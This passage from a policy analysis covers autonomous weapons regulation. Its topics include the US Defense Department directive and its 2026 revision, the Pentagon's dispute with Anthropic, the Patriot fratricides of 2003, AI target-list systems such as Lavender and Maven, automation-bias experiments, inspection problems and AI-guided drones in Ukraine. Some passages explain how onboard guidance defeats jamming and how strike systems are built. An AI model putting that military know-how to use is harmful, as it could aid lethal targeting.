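The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The directive also does not forbid the narrower class of weapons that attack people. It sets conditions, so a weapon that gave operators no way to deactivate its functions should fail the review. For weapons that can meet the conditions, the directive provides a procedure for approval or rejection.

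Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) acknowledges that the Defense Department is serious about having processes in place, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security problems. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch's partner in the review, warns in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive could make development easier instead of controlling it. This is plausible, because a company is more likely to invest in a weapon if it knows which officials must approve it and what they will ask. Someone who agrees with Arkin that good autonomous weapons would save lives could count easier development as a merit.

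It is hard to tell how strict the officials have been because the department does not publish their decisions. In 2019, seven years after the department created the senior review, the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch. An official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons, and a spokesperson gave much the same answer that September, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

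This silence has several possible explanations. The services may have avoided autonomous weapons because of the review, which would be a success for the standard. They may have fitted all their weapons into the exemptions or the semi-autonomous category. Or the officials may have approved several weapons in secret. Congress should know more than the public, because a law passed for the 2025 budget year requires yearly reports to its defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of these weapons. A later law requires the department to notify Congress of waivers. Foreign governments deciding whether to trust American restraint do not receive these reports.

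The nearest thing to an outside check is an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. It covered ten military AI projects, including weapons, surveillance tools and decision aids. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the officials in charge said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. A weapon that goes through the senior review must have a monitoring system to be approved. The survey does not show that anyone broke the directive, because some projects were at an early stage and not all of them were weapons. But it suggests that the department has too few people for this kind of work. The division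 that helps teach staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

### The political declaration of 2023

The directive binds no other country, but the United States has tried to spread its approach through the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the State Department issued on 9 November 2023. Governments that endorse it take on no legal obligation, but they promise measures much like the directive's, such as legal reviews, testing, and oversight by senior officials for the systems with the gravest consequences.

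As of 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the text, according to the latest count in the Congressional Research Service's primer. That is a respectable number after barely a year, and it supports the idea that governments will accept a standard more readily than a ban. But China and Russia had not endorsed it, and each endorsing state judges for itself what the promises require, so a government could sign without changing anything about its weapons.

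Because the directive does not restrain the main rivals of the United States, the government has a reason to loosen it whenever one of them appears to be getting ahead. American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A treaty that the rivals joined could weaken the incentive to loosen the directive, but only if each side could tell whether the other was complying.

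The department has its own reasons to keep strict tests, since a drone that mistakes an American vehicle for an enemy one can kill American soldiers. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, made this danger the main point of a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June 2026. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect its own forces and allies if a hurried revision of the directive shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. Tests kept for this reason protect friendly troops best. They also protect civilians if the same mistakes endanger them, but they do less for enemy soldiers trying to surrender.

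### The revision ordered in 2026

Gallego wrote because President Donald Trump had just ordered a new version of the directive. The January 2023 text was still the latest in March 2026. On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The yearly review gives the directive its first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The stated purpose is to keep pace with AI.

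The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version of the directive, so some of the 2023 rules may no longer apply. The law requires the department to tell the defence committees about any change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, but does not give them a veto.

Regular review is useful because a rule written for the weapons of 2012 will fit those of 2030 badly, and a treaty would take far longer to amend. CSIS, for example, would extend the definition to the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons, while Just Security would tighten the existing definitions rather than replace them. But an administration can relax the standard as quickly as it can improve it. Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

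In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. A new unified command normally needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's creation does not show that the standard has failed, since many of its drones may be remotely controlled or semi-autonomous. But its purpose is to field unmanned weapons quickly, so the reviewers could soon face many more requests.

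### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the department disagreed with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over a limit that the directive does not contain. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude and was one of four companies that won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) equates full autonomy with having people out of the loop.

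The company did not ask for a permanent ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones today.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. A district court in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay. According to the Congressional Research Service, this undid the injunction. In June The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* described the feud as ongoing.

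The June memorandum also requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical AI systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The government has a reasonable argument for these rules. A commander can hardly plan an operation around software that its maker may withdraw halfway through, and voters cannot remove a chief executive whose rules for war they dislike.

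However, the dispute showed how little the directive rules out. Nobody outside the government is known to have evidence that the department uses Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about whether to permit future use. Both could agree that such a weapon must be reliable, since the directive already requires tests against an enemy who adapts. They disagreed about who decides when it is reliable enough and whether anything should be prohibited until then. The only outright prohibition came from the supplier, and the government could punish the supplier and look for another.

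A contract that permits "any lawful use" also permits more than the directive does, because the directive is department policy and a use that breaks it may still be lawful. If the department relaxes its policy, a supplier that has accepted such a contract has no contractual ground to object, unless a law or a treaty forbids the use.

Some members of Congress want to close this gap. In June, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write review and verification requirements for autonomous weapons into federal law. Arms Control Today reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but in late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong safeguards into the defence law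 for 2027. A statute would stop the department from dropping the review on its own. But it would apply only to American forces, and unless it also prohibited some weapons, officials could still approve any weapon that passed the review.

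## Air defence and machine-made target lists: what human control is in use

The American directive relies on people using their judgment once a weapon is in service. The longest record of whether they do comes from air defence, where armies have run highly automated missile batteries for decades while requiring human control over them. More recently, some armies have begun to use software that proposes targets for people to approve.

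### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them as aircraft or particular kinds of missile. The system can require an operator to confirm each shot, or it can run in an automatic mode that fires unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets within two weeks, killing three airmen.

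The first jet was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

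Most of the failures occurred before that minute. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second method of identification that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. A Tornado descending to land met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about the surrounding airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

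American investigators attributed the misidentification to the transponder. They found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains how this arrangement led to the second shootdown. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later studied both incidents for the Army. In his account, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and one of them launched an interceptor. It searched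 for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and shot it down.

The official conclusion differed slightly. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In either version, adding people did not correct the computer's mistake. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who it believed had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

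### How the Army met its own standard

Hawley reports that Patriot and similar systems had to operate under "positive human control" for roughly twenty years, but that nobody clearly defined the term. Commanders and developers would confidently say they met the requirement, even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

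This matters for the premise that states would comply with a standard, because the Army's operators could not correct the machine even though the Army had not broken its rule. Under Horowitz and Scharre's stricter definition, the Tornado's attackers probably lacked meaningful control, since they knew too little about the target and had not trained to recognise false alarms. But it took a full inquiry to establish this. Even with the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses, British investigators said they could not have formed such an accurate picture without the US Army's help, and an enemy would not get that help.

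After the incidents, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to decisions about firing, and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

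Hawley wants crews to learn from hard cases when to trust the system. He does not conclude that people should approve every shot, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm them, and a crew that trusts the machine too little can fail as badly as one that trusts it too much. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise gives ship defences as a case in which a person in the loop can make the result worse. Hawley describes supervision itself as difficult, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

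### A low norm set by practice

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined automation in 28 air defence systems, along with well-known failures such as Iran's destruction of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. They argue that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced human control in particular situations and set a poor precedent for what counts as meaningful control (summarised in Bode 2021).

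Their study raises a problem for any standard based on current practice. Horowitz and Scharre took existing defences as examples of acceptable control because hardly anyone objects to them. If operators of those defences often cannot understand or question what the computer shows them, a standard based on them would allow the same weakness in new weapons. Many governments would also have a reason to prefer such a standard, because they already operate air defence systems. Drone Wars UK (2021), which helped publish the study, cites an estimate that 89 states do.

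The study gives better evidence that low human control exists than of how often it causes harm. It catalogues systems and well-known failures, but does not count the times a crew rightly held fire or the lives saved by fast interceptions. The failures may not have come mainly from automation, since frightened people also misidentify aircraft when little automation is involved. The argument about precedent does not depend on the failure rate, however, because states can come to accept a nominal role for the operator even if most interceptions go well.

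### Lavender

Operators have little time to respond to an incoming missile because it moves so fast. A lack of time to review a list of buildings or people to attack is largely a choice, since most of the targets will still be there in an hour.

The best-known system for making target lists is Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. They said the army knew that about a tenth of the names were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male.

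The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders could not tell from the strikes which account was true.

If the officers' figures were right, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five weeks of office work. About 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes, and checking for a man's voice or name would have caught only the women among them. Yet a person had selected every target, by the definition used for autonomous weapons. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) notes that Israel has used Lavender and similar systems for years to recommend targets, and the American military has since done much the same.

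### The strikes on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System supported almost all of the American strikes. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets and rank them. According to the Washington Institute, Anthropic's Claude provided a further layer of reasoning within Maven. Anthropic's refusal to permit fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented this use, because Maven proposes targets and does not attack them.

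Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that AI had helped them do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Some of that speed protects people. Another commander credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

The number of targets does not by itself show that people approved them carelessly. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts could still give each target an hour. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. Accounts from people who know how the process worked are better evidence. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to check the intelligence, and he expects mistakes as a result.

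The worst known mistake came on the first day, when missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. Military records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, partly because of staff cuts.

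Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the strike or carried it out. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. If so, the strike on the school shows how little a person's final decision can do to prevent a mistake. That person needed separate information, such as a recent photograph, or a colleague whose job was to look for civilians. More time to reread the same outdated record would not have helped. O'Connor reports that the causes also included ignored warnings, which suggests that some of this information was available.

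Like the staff who reviewed the school, the people who fired on the Tornado had to judge a machine's output largely from the data that had caused its error. Article 36's demand for adequate information about each target addresses this problem only if "adequate" means that some of the information comes from another source.

Outsiders cannot tell how much control people had over the Minab strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that members of Congress wanted to see the results of the investigation. A congressman asked for them again in October, but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. The UN mission could identify the kind of missile and count the dead, but this evidence does not show what the approving officer saw or how long they looked.

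Maven was used in Somalia before the war in Iran. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation of that early use for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The rise alone does not show that Maven caused it, because the number and kind of strikes may have changed at the same time. But it counts against the assumption that better analysis automatically leads to fewer civilian deaths.

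Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, suggested a reason to O'Connor. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, not that a machine makes the decision instead of a person. He added that armies could ask for software that helps prevent civilian harm but rarely do.

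### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead people to favour a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, and so weaken their ability to control the system. Reports from inside Central Command suggest that this happened in 2026, but they cannot show how common it is or who is most prone to it.

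Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds without time pressure and learned after each whether they were right. Then they did ten harder rounds, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

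After most answers, participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and they chose at random whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and had to keep their first answer.

They changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right, so it contradicted their first answer about half the time. If people seldom abandoned an answer that the advice supported, they changed their answer in almost half of the rounds where the advice contradicted it.

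After controlling for other factors, people were only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer when told that the algorithm advising them was extensively tested than when told it was unfinished. A warning label on a targeting program might therefore do little to make its users more careful.

Familiarity with AI mattered more. Among people who got advice from the algorithm, those who knew least about AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer, compared with 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on a new system could make them trust it more, and they would learn its limits only with longer experience. That fits Hawley's complaint that the Army moved Patriot crews on too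 soon.

The experiment measures how often people change their answers, not how often automation leads them into error. Its participants were also poor at the task: they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so it was often reasonable for them to defer. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. But trained operators would surely recognise more aircraft, and they would know that a wrong answer could kill someone. Training might make them more independent or, as with the Patriot crews, less so.

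### What a standard would reach and a ban would not

A cruise missile that flies to coordinates that an officer approved is not an autonomous weapon, even if a computer proposed them and the officer approved them in five seconds. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would therefore not have affected Maven or Lavender. Neither the campaigners' proposed treaty nor the ICRC's proposal covers software that only recommends targets, and even Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict scheme allows it by default.

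The target-list software contributed to thousands of strikes in a few weeks, while attacks by weapons acting entirely alone still seem to be rare. This is a good reason to put effort into human control. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from people relying on it too much, not from autonomy itself. Someone who accepts that view has reason to care more about how people review targets than about whether a weapon has a confirm button.

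If the standard under negotiation in Geneva covered only weapons that fit the expert group's definition, it would also miss machine-made target lists, and states would have to extend it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes how the debate over military AI began with autonomous weapons, while armies have increasingly used AI in targeting decisions too.

The wording would matter just as much, because a standard that requires "human approval" would permit a 20-second check of a person's sex. A useful standard would probably require reviewers to have information that the program did not use, limit how many targets each person may review in a shift, and make the army investigate what its strikes hit. Armies would resist these requirements because they reduce the speed that makes the software attractive.

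A ban could also increase the need for such a standard. If a treaty prohibited weapons that attack people without human approval, a manufacturer could add a confirm button and sell much the same weapon. The protection the treaty gave would then depend on how carefully operators checked each attack before confirming it.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector could examine a weapon's hardware and software, the logs of its use, and its operators' training records. The table compares a ban on weapons that attack without approval with a standard that requires informed approval.

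| Evidence | Under the ban | Under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Is there a radio link through which someone could approve an attack? | Does the operator have a usable display and a way to stop the attack? |
| Software | Can the program attack without an approval signal? | How broad are the target criteria, and what does the program show the operator? |
| Logs | Did a person approve each strike? | How long did the person have, and what did they see? |
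| Training records | Of little use | Have operators practised with false alarms and faulty data? |

Inspectors enforcing a ban would have simpler questions to answer, but they would face some of the same obstacles. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same camera, processor and warhead. A radio link proves only that someone could approve an attack, since some drones can already finish an attack alone if the link fails. Governments would also hesitate to show inspectors their software, because an enemy who knew how a weapon recognises tanks could disguise its tanks. If the program learned to recognise targets from examples, inspectors would have to test it, because they could not tell from its code what it might mistake for a tank.

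Logs could reveal more if the army kept them honestly and let someone read them. They would settle most questions under the ban, but they could mislead under the standard. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong ones and approves the rest of the list, while a careless reviewer rejects only five. Their approval rates, 96% for the careful reviewer and 99.5% for the careless one, would look similar in a log, but the careful reviewer lets through ten mistakes and the careless one 45.

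An army could tell the careful reviewer from the careless one by adding 100 proposals it knows to be false to the list, with safeguards to stop anyone from acting on them. The careful reviewer would reject about 80 and the careless one about ten. Airport security services test their staff similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. Such tests would let the army measure its own compliance with a standard, but foreign governments would have to trust its figures or get access to the tests.

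A software update can undo either a ban or a standard. In a drone that waits for an operator's approval, the requirement may be a single setting, which an army could change on thousands of drones overnight without altering how they look to inspectors. Under a standard, an update could widen the target criteria or shorten the time for review while leaving the confirm button in place.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if anyone alters the program. They could later check whether a weapon still runs the same version. But armies have good reasons to update weapons often, for instance when an enemy changes its camouflage or jamming, and the American directive requires engineers to be able to reprogram autonomous weapons quickly. Each update would need a new inspection, and a country at war is unlikely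 to wait for one.

A physical lock would be harder to undo. Engineers could build the firing circuit to close only after receiving a coded signal from an operator. An army would have to rebuild each weapon to remove the requirement, which would give other states more time to notice a violation. But the weapon could not fire when jamming cut the radio link, so the armies that most want autonomy would have the strongest reason to refuse the lock.

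## Drones in Ukraine: why states want to keep autonomous weapons

Ukraine and Russia constantly jam each other's drones, so operators' signals often fail. Both countries have responded by installing onboard computers that can finish an attack without an operator. It would therefore be hard to persuade either army to accept a lock that stops a drone from attacking unless an operator signals it to. The war shows fairly clearly what armies would give up under a ban or a strict standard of control, and why they might refuse both.

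### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

The usual strike drone at the front is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone carrying explosives. Its pilot watches live video and steers by hand until the drone hits something. The video and steering commands travel by radio. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains how this radio link breaks. The study, from early 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers.

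A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the frequencies the drone uses, which drowns out the pilot's commands. Russian units place portable jammers beside valuable equipment, and each one protects the area within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 70 km/h takes about 13 seconds to cross the last 250 metres, during which the pilot cannot steer it. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too, and hills or buildings can also block the signal.

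Onboard guidance lets the pilot make the last decision before the drone reaches the jammed area. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks on to it, typically from about a kilometre away. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target through the camera and steers toward it, even after jamming cuts contact with the pilot. Guidance also helps against moving vehicles, because the radio link can lag by two or three seconds, and a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

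A drone used in this way is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has picked the target, as with a homing missile. But once the link fails, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car stops beside the target.

### Hit rates, cost and numbers

According to CSIS, onboard guidance raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so an army can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

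To illustrate the effect on costs with invented prices, suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, while a guided one costs $700 and hits 75% of the time. The army would spend about $3,300 per hit with the ordinary drone and about $930 with the guided one. The guided drone would cost less per hit at any price below $2,500.

The hit rates are rough because they come from interviews, some with companies that sell the technology, and not from a controlled comparison. A hit means that the drone struck within a "reasonable radius", so it may have hit a tank somewhere other than its weakest point. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, but that very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. Guidance therefore adds less for an expert. Its greater value may be that a beginner can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

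In 2024 Ukraine started buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it acquired that year. The total has risen sharply since then. Ukraine's procurement agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, according to *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025). *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported in October 2026 that deliveries were running at almost 3.7 times the previous year's level.

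The number of guided drones seems to be growing even faster. Germany is paying for 50,000 FPV drones with autonomous targeting software from the American company Auterion, as Chiu (2026) reports in *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine*. In September a defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can fly more than 200 km and can detect, track and attack targets by itself, but this does not show how often a person still chose the target.

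### What people still decide

In early 2025 CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield. Computers navigated without GPS, recognised and tracked vehicles and people, and steered drones on the final approach to a target, but they seldom handled every step of finding, choosing and attacking one. People decided whether to attack and could override the machine. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled all the machines remotely.

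Much of this still held in 2026. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the current state as "task-level autonomy". In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the final approach.

The clearest exception is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the wreckage. An operator had apparently programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to the petrol station and find a final target there by itself, such as a propane tank. The Molniya drones that hit the city had cameras but no antennas for contacting a pilot, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. They contained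 Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars each. Ukrainian experts said they had read the code and seen which kinds of objects the drone could recognise and attack.

Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, although Nvidia confirmed the make of the computers from photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, and it does not seem to have mistaken anyone for a propane tank. Russia could argue that its operator selected the petrol station and the drone chose only where to hit it, which might make the weapon semi-autonomous under the American directive. But nobody could see what the drone had found or stop it.

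Three days before the deaths, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had already described such drones as in mass use over the city. Ukraine is testing something similar. In July, Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister for the first half of 2026, said that a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio link had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026). Ukraine also uses Bumblebee drones, which can work with or without a pilot and are made by a company of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

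### What armies want from autonomy

Resistance to jamming is the most urgent reason for autonomy in Ukraine. A drone that sends no radio signals is also harder to detect, and Zakharchenko warns that the Molniya may evade conventional drone detectors. Blanchard adds that weapons without a link can go where no signal reaches and keep searching there.

Autonomy also saves time. The political scientist Frank Sauer points out in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) that every remote command arrives with some delay, so a weapon that needs no commands has a tactical advantage over one that does. Autonomy also allows larger attacks. If each drone needs a pilot until the last kilometre, an army can attack with only as many drones at once as it has pilots.

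Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia, so sparing its soldiers may be its most important reason for wanting autonomous weapons. CSIS describes taking soldiers out of direct combat as an "existential necessity" for Ukraine's armed forces. Fedorov says that drones already cause about 95% of Russian casualties along the front, and that robots should do the fighting wherever possible. Some generals think he is out of touch with trench warfare.

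States also want autonomous weapons because each hit costs less and because they fear falling behind. "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons," Fedorov said in May, in an interview that Kramer recounts in *Enter the killer robots*. "Countries that possess them will be protected."

A standard of control would take away some but not all of these advantages. The table is based on a fairly strict standard, under which a person must choose each target, except when a supervised weapon defends against incoming missiles or drones.

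| Incentive | What would remain under the standard |
|---|---|
| Resistance to jamming | Most of it, if the pilot can lock on before the link fails; none for a drone that has to search alone |
| Speed | All of it in defence against incoming objects, less in attack |
| Mass | Less, because each drone needs a person's attention for part of its flight |
| Fewer soldiers at risk | Most of it, because pilots can sit well behind the front |
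| Lower cost | Most of it, because the saving comes mainly from guidance on the final approach |
| Fear of falling behind | All of it, unless rivals can be seen to comply |

Armies can also resist jamming without autonomy. Some drones trail a long optical fibre that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. Ukraine authorised 650 types of drone between January and September 2026, and 231 of them use such fibres, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026). The length of the fibre limits a drone's range, and each drone still needs a pilot. But because fibre is available, armies would give up less under a strict standard than they would if autonomy were the only answer to jamming.

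The campaigners' treaty would also allow guidance on the final approach, since the pilot has picked the target, and would let a drone search alone for tanks if limits on area and time kept it under meaningful human control. Ukraine would mainly lose drones that look for soldiers without a pilot. That loss would probably be modest for now. Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the AI mostly identifies military equipment, not soldiers. But the ZIR, a guidance kit in the CSIS study, already recognises infantry as well as tanks, trucks and civilian cars, and its makers want it to find and attack targets by itself. An army that plans to take its soldiers out of the trenches will want another way to stop enemy infantry from occupying them.

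### Spending and the fear of a lone rival

Governments are spending heavily on these weapons. Russia plans to spend about $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky's description of internal Russian documents (Zoria, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, 2026). The figure comes from Russia's enemy and covers the full cost of the weapons, some of which may have little autonomy. Ukraine signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military*, 2026).

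Comparable figures for the United States and China are hard to give because armies buy much of their autonomy as software inside larger weapons. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous weapons by the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control*. China's policy of "civil-military fusion" steers commercial technology toward military uses, so its defence budget probably does not show the whole effort.

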